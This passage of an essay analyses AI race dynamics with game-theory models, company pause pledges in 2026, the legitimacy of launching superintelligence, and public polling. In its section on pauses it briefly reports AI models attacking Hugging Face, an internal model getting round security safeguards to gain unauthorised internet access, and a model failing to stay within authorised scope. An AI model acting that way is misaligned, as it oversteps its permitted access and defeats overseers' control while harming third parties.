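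At r = 1/4, both companies start and both are better off. At r = 3/4, both still start, because a company that starts gets the whole benefit but bears only half of the damage. Each loses 1/2, when both would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which occurs only when r is between 1/2 and 1. At r = 3/2, a company's half of the damage outweighs the benefit, so each should hold back even if the other starts.

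Since r is expected damage, it depends on how bad a catastrophe would be as well as how likely it is. With a launch risk of 10%, r is 1/4 if the harm from a catastrophe is two and a half times as large as the benefit, and 3/2 if it is fifteen times as large. Two people who agree on the launch risk can therefore disagree about which game the companies are playing.

Conitzer writes that his argument would be the same if a rival's start helped or hurt you in other ways. Those effects wouldn't change the decision to start, but they would change how much both companies regret it. If you lose 1/2 in business or influence when a rival starts, even without an accident, then both starting is worse than neither starting once r passes 1/4. The more the companies fear losing to each other, the less danger it takes to create a Prisoner's Dilemma.

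Most people at the event would have put r well above 3/2. If they were right and the damages from separate launches added up, no company would gain by starting. A company that races must then think either that the danger is smaller or that its own launch would add little to a danger that is coming anyway.

### The flammable house

Conitzer also considers the case in which a second launch adds nothing to the danger. Perhaps self-improving AI always ends humanity or never does, and nobody knows which. At r = 3/2 the payoffs are then:

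| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| A holds back | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A should too, because 0 is better than −1/2. If B starts, A should too, because the damage will happen anyway and A can at least get the benefit. Mutual restraint and mutual building are therefore both stable, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

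Conitzer prefers a story about two people who each rent half of a duplex. The builders cut corners and may have used extremely flammable materials. If they did, a candle in either half will burn down the whole house and everything in it, though both tenants would escape. Both tenants like candles, but neither would light one if they lived there alone. If one tenant is lighting candles anyway, however, the other does not make the house any safer by going without.

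It seems crazy for two people to end up like this when they could both leave the candles unlit. Conitzer's best explanation is that they got there gradually. They used to light tiny candles that gave off little heat, until one day the shops had only large ones. By then each expected the other to light candles out of habit. AI companies may likewise expect one another to push ahead with self-improvement because they have always pushed ahead with weaker systems.

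How much A needs to trust B depends on the payoffs. At r = 3/2, starting gives A −1/2 whatever B does, while holding back gives A −3/2 if B starts and 0 otherwise. A should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance of B starting is less than one in three. At r = 3, that threshold rises to two in three. Greater danger makes restraint easier in this game, but a company that is certain its rival will start should start too, however large r is.

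Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. If a second launch adds half as much damage as the first, the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and a problem of trust when r is between 1 and 2. Above 2, restraint is best whatever the rival does. The risks of extinction can't add up fully, because extinction can happen only once. Two independent launches with a 50% risk each would have a combined risk of 75% rather than 100%.

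### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism often made of a moratorium on superintelligence, that each country would do better to break it, is true only if governments fear losing the race more than losing control of the AI. In the paper's model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If a racing state builds superintelligence first, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win, though more slowly.

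A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. Each state loses C in a catastrophe, and σ measures how uncertain the states are about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5 on average. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to 82%, but any victory then carries the 15% risk. Under the paper's formulas, breaking the pause stops being worthwhile once C is above about 1.6.

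C must be much higher to stop a race that is already under way. A state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the state still racing will probably win. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the flammable house.

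The same formulas give these ranges for C when the two states are equally capable:

| Assumptions | Both race | Either is stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

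If one state has a large lead, it may be the only one to pause. Suppose it has an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The leader should pause whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. Its rival should keep racing until C is above about 3.6, because the leader's pause is the rival's best chance to catch up.

The model favours a moratorium by assuming that a pause removes all the danger and still lets somebody win. Governments would find a pause less attractive if they expected it to leave some risk or to end with nobody building anything. If racing carried a 50% risk instead of 15%, a mutual pause would be stable at almost any cost of catastrophe (C), but a state would gain by pausing alone only if C were above about 73. The threshold is this high because a state in the model gains more speed the more safety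 it gives up, so a cautious state has almost no chance against a reckless one.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This is evidence that officials worry about AI, but it doesn't show whether their C is above or below 1.6. Roussel and colleagues also accept that competition still dominates.

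Governments also disagree about how high W is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which would put W at 1. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence, and others who expect spies to make any lead short-lived. If these sceptics are right, W is lower and a mutual pause is easier to sustain.

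Rendall and colleagues add a danger that the model omits. A race could start a war before anyone built a superintelligence, because a state that feared falling behind for good might attack first. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each think they were ahead. They do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, but they warn that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

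### Launching at a loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion. It models a winner-take-all race between two sides that can each launch an AGI. Each side compares its payoff from launching first with its payoff from coming second.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an aligned system is worth 50, launching costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, and a catastrophe would cost each side 400. The payoffs are:

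launching first: 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 400 − 10 = −50

coming second: −0.2 × 400 = −80

Both sides expect to lose, but the one that launches loses 30 less. If the catastrophe means a loss of 800 instead of 400, the payoffs become −130 and −160, and launching is still better by 30. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the comparison because both sides suffer it equally. Tan calls this the cancellation effect, and calls the range in which a side launches at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, a side would launch for any system worth more than 12.5, although it would break even only at 112.5. As the catastrophe gets worse, the break-even value rises and the launch threshold stays the same, so the region grows.

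The algebra is correct, but it applies only if each side is sure that the other will launch. Tan assumes this because he is modelling a race that is already under way. If neither side launched, both would get 0, which is better than −50. If A is unsure whether B will launch, it should wait as long as it puts the chance below 62.5% with the catastrophe at 400, or below about 81% with the catastrophe at 800. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter a launch when there is some doubt about whether the rival will launch. Tan's race corresponds to the bad outcome in the flammable house, and the rivals could still coordinate on the good one, in which neither launches.

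Tan then supposes that each side believes it is the safer builder, although they can't both be right. If A thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and B's has only 70%, coming second is worth −120 to A, and the advantage of launching first grows from 30 to 70. Tan calls the extra 40 a "saviour premium". This premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about AI can have the strongest reason to race.

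Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A company could post a large deposit and forfeit it if it launched without a safety certificate. In the example, the deposit would have to be 800, twice each side's loss from the catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, the winner could have to share the prize, and in the example the loser would need to receive about 47% of it.

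### The most optimistic builder

Somebody may launch a superintelligence against the general judgement even if nobody wants to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who care only about the common good, each able to take some action alone. If each acts on their own judgement, the action will happen more often than it should, because only one person has to overestimate its value.

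Suppose a launch would be a mistake, and each laboratory that could launch has an independent 10% chance of thinking otherwise. The chance of a launch is 10% with one laboratory, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

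The figures would be lower if the laboratories tended to make the same mistakes. For example, if they all relied on the same flawed safety test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance would stay closer to 10%. The problem is also limited at present because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, but cheaper computers would make it worse.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people would be less willing to act alone when others in the same position disagree. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. That is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea. But past experience is a poor guide to the kind of mistake that matters most here, one that ends humanity, because nobody would be left to record it.

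The curse can also cause the flammable-house problem. Suppose one company thinks r is 1/4 and starts. A second company thinks r is 3/2 and would have preferred that nobody start. But if its own launch adds nothing to the danger, it now does better by starting too.

### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One would expect this from a company that thinks its rivals will carry on regardless, since by pausing alone it would lose the race and prevent little of the danger.

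OpenAI has stopped on its own several times. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its training after its models attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI said this pause hurt its competitive position, according to *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (Business Standard). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

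Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning limited disasters, will not stop a race unless they change the payoffs. Small incidents made OpenAI, a leading company, pause while its rivals were free to continue, but such incidents do change the payoffs for the company responsible. If its agents break into other people's computers, it faces lawsuits and angry customers that its rivals don't. The pauses show that a company will stop to fix its own system, but they are weak evidence about whether it would give up a lead to avoid a danger that everybody shares.

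By August, the tech writer M. G. Siegler thought the leading companies were "sort of paused". In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), he compares this to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. He says the comparison is imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement.

Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. Employees wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. Conitzer quotes his charge that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Staff can change the companies' incentives if enough of them refuse to work for a reckless company, because recklessness then puts that company at a disadvantage to its rivals.

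On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which doesn't slow anything down by itself. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

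They had not agreed on how much to slow down or what would happen to a company that didn't. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no need for a slowdown, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports. A slowdown would reduce the need for the equipment his company sells. In August, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

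At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord can't end a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a company would still gain by breaking it. It could help in the flammable house if the auditors gave each company good reason to believe that the others were holding back, but it doesn't commit any company to a slower pace.

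### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted more time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it.

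Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. This rule restricts use inside the laboratory, where self-improvement would begin, so it addresses the risk more directly than delaying a release would. But the waiting period is very short, and Anthropic exempts safety research, which can be hard to separate from capabilities research.

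The blog Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Its post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that the company kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Anthropic listed its shares ten days later, but it had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing for the share sale. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. UA.News reports that smaller experiments continued and will make up some of the lost time. But the company also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

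A pause does little to build trust if rivals can't verify it. If A has stopped but B can't tell, B's best choice doesn't change. B may also suspect that A is pausing for its own benefit. Better protection against theft helps a company keep its lead, so even a company that cared only about winning might delay training to improve its security.

Anthropic's strongest claim to have given something up concerns an earlier model, Mythos. Tech Trenches cites an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead. If the estimate is right, this goes further than the six-week delay, but it is also the company's own account. Anthropic delayed releasing a model that already existed and that it could still use internally. No leading company has shown that it would stay behind for good rather than build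 something it considered too dangerous.

Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it competes at the frontier and uses its success to spread good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this works but objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. A company also loses much less by copying a safety practice than by giving up a lead, so the spread of safety practices is weak evidence that companies would follow one another in giving up a lead.

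### Asking for a law

In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities and letting developers raise the limits as safety improved. They wanted common standards so that a company that spent longer on safety would not lose to one that didn't. Leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

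A company in a Prisoner's Dilemma has good reason to ask for a law that binds it. At r = 3/4, each company gains 1/4 by starting, whatever the other does, so a penalty of more than 1/4 that was sure to be imposed would make restraint the better choice for both. Both would then end up at 0 instead of −1/2. In the flammable house, a penalty could be useful even if it were never imposed, because each company would have more reason to expect the others to hold back.

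Companies might also want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning a leading company shaping the rules to keep out competitors. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, quoted by UA.News, notes that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so a slower race would help the laboratories become profitable. Conitzer doubts that any company would advertise how much harm its product could do, and he believes many of the employees who warn about the risks are sincere. But a slower race could be profitable even if the risk were zero, so we can't tell from companies' support for joint limits how large they think r is.

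American companies may not be legally allowed to slow down together. UA.News reports that a private agreement between competitors could count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Congress could remove that obstacle by ordering the slowdown. Developers in China could still continue, and Amodei writes that the American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them.

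## Who is entitled to decide, and on what conditions

If Congress ordered American companies to slow down, it would be acting for voters who could remove its members. A company that starts a self-improving system has no such mandate, yet a failed launch would kill people everywhere. In November 2026, just before Anthropic listed its shares, at least 80 technology researchers, executives and academics signed a protest accusing the company of racing to build what it warns could escape human control, and of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Max Tegmark, one of the signatories, urged investors to think twice. Investors at least choose to buy the shares and would get some of the profit, but people who have never heard of Anthropic would face the same risk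 of death.

### When one may put others at risk

Everybody puts other people at some risk, for example by driving. A rule against all such risks would make ordinary life impossible, so the question is which ones are permissible.

One possible condition for a launch is that everyone at risk consents. This works for surgery, but people who refused a launch would still be exposed to its risks. If 99.9% of eight billion people agreed, eight million would still have refused, and about two billion children are too young to give meaningful consent. This condition would therefore forbid any launch, even one with a risk of one in a billion. It is too strict, because it would also forbid most power stations and airports. But a lack of consent surely matters more when the risk is large and nobody can avoid it.

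People who would die while waiting can reply that they never agreed to a ban either. But a ban leaves them with an illness they already have, while a launch puts healthy people in new danger, and most people think killing is worse than failing to save. A dying patient may take an experimental drug, but may not put it in the city's water supply, even if that is the only way to get it. Still, a government that stops a willing researcher is doing more than failing to help, and if the launch risk were one in a billion, the dying would have the better claim.

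Another possible condition is that the risks and benefits be shared fairly. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test, because drivers endanger one another and all get to travel. A launch would share the risks and benefits less evenly. At a 10% risk of death, someone with five years left would lose half a year on average, and a child with 70 years left would lose seven. The old and sick also have the most to gain from an early launch, as Bostrom argues. The company's owners would make a profit as well, and hardly anyone else could impose a comparable risk on them in return.

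A developer could make a launch fairer by promising everybody a share of the benefits. But it could keep that promise only if it still controlled the system afterwards, and nobody could compensate people who died as a result of the launch.

The harm of waiting counts for more when deaths are added up. About 62 million people die each year, so about 310 million would die during a five-year delay. That is also the expected death toll of a launch with a 3.9% risk of killing everyone. The comparison assumes that the system would have prevented all the deaths during the delay, starting on its first day. Even if it did, most of the people who die during a delay are old, while a failed launch would also kill every child.

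The third answer is that a fair vote can authorise a risk. Governments build nuclear power stations over the objections of people who live nearby, and many of us accept this because the objectors could vote and can try to reverse the decision later. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so a vote in the United States would leave out nearly everyone at risk. The losing side also could not use the next election to reverse a failed launch, or to remove a system that held decisive power after a successful launch. Many countries require more than a simple majority to change their constitutions, and the case for requiring it here is stronger.

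People not yet born cannot consent or vote. If a launch killed everyone, they would never exist, so it is hard to say who had been wronged, even if their absence is an enormous loss on the impersonal view. If the launch succeeded, they would have to live with whatever arrangement the launchers had made. Somebody alive now would have to represent them, and a legislature is better suited to this than a company.

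Democratic authorisation seems the most workable of these rules, provided it includes people well beyond one country and voters know how they would share in the benefits. Under all three rules, a company's belief that it would be more careful than its rivals does not entitle it to decide alone.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

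The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement had 32,214 signatures soon after its launch (thezvi, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*) and 71,390 by late July 2026, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

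The signatories had different reasons for signing. Bengio talks about advancing safely toward superintelligence, and Stuart Russell, another AI scientist, says the statement demands adequate safety measures and is not a ban "in the usual sense". The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would by definition be a power we could neither understand nor control. If he is right, no scientific consensus could satisfy the first condition.

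The first condition also contains two tests, because the system has to be both safe and controllable. A superintelligence that looked after everyone but nobody could overrule might be safe, but it would not be controllable. As written, the statement therefore rules out benign management, even if scientists were sure it would go well.

The statement does not say how safe a superintelligence must be. thezvi, who signed it, doubts that anyone can ever prove one safe and thinks people should instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level, since not building one also has large downsides. Scientists can try to estimate whether the risk is 1% or 10%, but whether 1% is acceptable is not a scientific question, so it belongs under the second condition, public agreement. The public would then need to know the scientists' estimate before being asked to agree.

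Somebody would also have to choose the scientists who judge the risk. The developers' own staff have the best evidence but also the most to gain. Suppose a panel of 100 independent scientists could see all the evidence, and at least 90 had to agree that the risk was below a stated limit. Eleven could then block a launch. The choice of panel would matter nearly as much as the choice of limit, because a panel that resembled MIRI's leadership, who expect extinction, would never approve a launch, while one that resembled the superforecasters of 2022 might approve it quickly.

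The statement and Hardin's press release also differ on when the prohibition would start to apply. The statement describes a system that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most". A system that significantly outperformed everyone on two-thirds of such tasks would meet the second definition but not the first. Legislators in Britain and the United States would have to settle the definition before they could write such conditions into law.

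### Trying to list the conditions

The FAR.AI working group of October 2026 shows how far specialists are from a consensus. Its leader wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. Conitzer and the others were also sceptical, but stayed after being assured that the outcome was not fixed in advance. Over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions, on the understanding that several would probably have to hold at once.

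The simpler suggestions, such as fixing software vulnerabilities, would be large engineering jobs, but people know roughly what they involve. The hardest was a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity and the world. Nobody knows what work would satisfy that condition or how to tell when it was finished.

Part of the problem was that the members first had to agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement, including whether it still counts if people do some of the steps, or if they only supply chips and approve what the AI proposes. Conitzer thought the deeper problem was that the members had different levels of AI ability in mind. Someone who imagines a much stronger version of today's AI will want better computer security, including in the automated laboratories that people are now building, while someone who imagines an AI running its own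 factories will worry about space probes. If people can no longer follow the system's reasoning at all, it is hard to name a condition they could check once the process was under way.

Developers may be imagining something milder than their critics are. Conitzer points out that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* expects ordinary bottlenecks to limit how fast life changes for most people even after full self-improvement, partly because more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. People can hardly consent to a launch if the company asking them has a different outcome in mind from the one they fear. Such bottlenecks would weaken the case for hurrying, since a treatment for ageing might need a trial that long.

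Conitzer finds the less ambitious conditions unsatisfying and wants, before anything else, a coherent way of thinking about the likely outcomes. He does not expect having AI do the alignment research to remove that need. If researchers automate that work completely, building the automated researcher is the last alignment work humans do, and he doubts they can do it well without understanding the dangers. He also notes that leading models have failed in new ways during the past two years, and is not sure anyone clearly anticipated those failures.

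The group was small, and most people at the event already opposed recursive self-improvement, so we can't infer from its views what AI scientists in general would require. But if people who share a concern for safety can't agree on what they are trying to prevent, a broad consensus that they have prevented it must be a long way off.

### What the polls show

FLI published a poll of American adults with its statement. Hardin reports that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the current unregulated development. These figures appear to come from different questions, though people often present them as opposite answers to the same one.

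The press release leaves out the sample size and the exact wording, and the consumer group Public Citizen summarises the same poll differently. In its version, the 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, and the 5% wanted AI developed "as quickly as possible". A pause on advanced AI would stop much more development than a ban on superintelligence would. Public Citizen also reports that 17% said nobody should ever develop "expert-level AI", and another 40% wanted a halt until it was provably safe and controllable. Tegmark, FLI's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to count everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, including anyone who was unsure.

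Since FLI campaigns for the prohibition, independent polls are better evidence. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% wanted a pause and 30.6% to 39.8% wanted development to continue (Irtafax, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, 2026). Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany (Digi24, *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*). Of the 2,064 Americans surveyed, 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026).

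The wording probably increased support for a pause. Respondents could say either that AI is good enough now and development should pause to reduce the risks, or that it should continue for the sake of significant benefits. Anyone content with today's AI could choose the pause without feeling they were giving up much. The day after that poll closed, YouGov began a survey of 2,051 American adults for CBS, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and they preferred to slow it down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States could do both only if China slowed down too, or if it was far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.

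Wording matters at least as much in questions about extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% thought it almost certainly would. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reports a similar French figure of 62.3% for at least a moderate risk. But when ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked in October, only 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. All of these results could be accurate, because a person can be concerned about something they think unlikely, but they are very weak evidence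 of how likely extinction is.

Many respondents had probably never thought about superintelligence before somebody asked them. In a nine-country survey reported in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026), 41% to 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or said they did not know. A question with only two firm answers can hide this indecision. The news may also have affected the Politico poll, which began the day after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier appeared. But the news can't fully explain the preference for caution, because the FLI poll found the same preference almost a year earlier.

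Polls with quite different wordings also show this preference. The Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 64% of Americans chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in October 2026 over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That question may be the closest to the statement's second condition. It is safe to say that strong public buy-in does not exist in the United States today. It is much harder to say what would show that it did, because none of these polls measured what risk people would accept for a cure for ageing, or whether they would change their minds after a disaster or a medical breakthrough.

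The six countries in the Politico poll also contain only about 8% of the world's people. According to GZERO Media (2026), Public First has surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That result measures worry, so we can't use it to tell whether people support or oppose superintelligence.

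A citizens' assembly would provide better evidence than a poll. Randomly chosen people from many countries would question experts on both sides for several days before giving their view, and elected governments could then vote on it. A developer should not organise the assembly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, recalls hearing people there say they needed to "sell the public on AGI" so that the public would let them build it.

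### A veto on a cure

Some people argue that because a superintelligence might cure ageing, nobody may forbid building one. They say a mostly young and healthy majority would be voting to withhold the only treatment that could save the old, and that we don't usually let a majority vote to sacrifice a minority's lives.

People may die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured, which is a serious objection to a careless or permanent ban. But it doesn't establish a right to launch, because it sets no limit on the risk. Someone with a month to live could use the same argument to justify a 90% chance of killing everyone. The argument also assumes that the cures require superintelligence. The preacher Johnnie Moore, one of the signatories, wants people to develop powerful AI tools quickly to cure diseases, but not autonomous machines that nobody can control. If such tools would take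 longer, people who die in the meantime have a real complaint. That gives them a strong claim to more medical research and regular reviews of the ban, but not a right to endanger everyone else.

Others object that demanding consensus amounts to a permanent veto. One of thezvi's readers asks whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, ever met the two conditions, and suspects they are an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. The reader is probably right about the history, but mobile phones can't kill everyone, and regulators already demand evidence before anyone may sell products that can do great harm, such as medicines. However, a drug's maker has to convince a named agency with published tests, and doesn't need a consensus of all scientists or the support of the public. The statement names no agency, test or review date, so officials could keep a ban in place by never deciding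 that the conditions had been met.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has a similar worry. He says he would have kept quiet if the statement had said nobody should ever build superintelligence. He is concerned about the phrase "until proven safe" because he doesn't see how existing research could continue under that rule. Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had assumed the conditions were a compromise to win over people like Ball.

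Tegmark replies that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answers that a ban on child labour is far easier to implement. A short statement can show that people oppose something without including a draft law, but it can't show that a workable law exists. thezvi adds that many of the critics don't expect superintelligence for years, in which case a sensible version of the ban would hardly affect anyone yet. This was less reassuring by late 2026, because some people inside the companies thought superintelligence was close.

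### Whether anyone is deciding

In an essay on X on 22 November 2026, Meta's Alexandr Wang rejected as "lazy" a view in the AI industry that superintelligence is inevitable and the only task is to make it safe, as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports. If superintelligence were inevitable, there would be little point in asking who may decide to build it.

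Wang thinks AI already has the intelligence to surpass people in every field and lacks only know-how, experiments and connections to existing systems. His main evidence was a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge said on 20 November that he had found the proof with Claude, and, according to the Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, independent mathematicians considered it almost certainly valid. Wang reasons that AI research is much less demanding than such a proof, so AI will probably automate it soon. That doesn't quite follow, because a computer can check a proof step by step, whereas researchers may need months and many chips to find out whether a new way of training works.

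Wang also finds it hard to imagine humans keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. He wants the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its "default path", but the Free Press Journal notes that he does not say whether Meta is on that path. In a second post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". He pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model, its signature on the White House accord, and Mark Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to use most of their computing power for serving customers instead of for self-improvement.

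The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian agreed with the thrust of the essay but noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that a government should force it to. He proposed, in comments quoted by Common Dreams, that developers immediately stop training new frontier models, that a deal be negotiated with China, and that society deliberate broadly before going further. He thinks industry leaders avoid this option because it would take power away from them, and he wants democratic government to set the agenda.

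Fithian has found the gap in Wang's argument. If the outcome depends on choices made over the next year, as Wang says, then the people who go ahead are responsible for doing so and can't excuse themselves by saying that it would have happened anyway. Wang leaves those choices to the leaders of the companies without giving any reason why they should be the ones to make them.

### Which question to settle first

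Yudkowsky and Soares would postpone much of this discussion. In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they advise world leaders to decide now whether to rush ahead, and to treat what to do with a superintelligence that somebody knew how to make safe as a separate question. They call the second question a trap for now, because it makes superintelligence look like a prize. A government that believes the winner will choose the system's values has a reason to race, but in their view the winner would die with everyone else.

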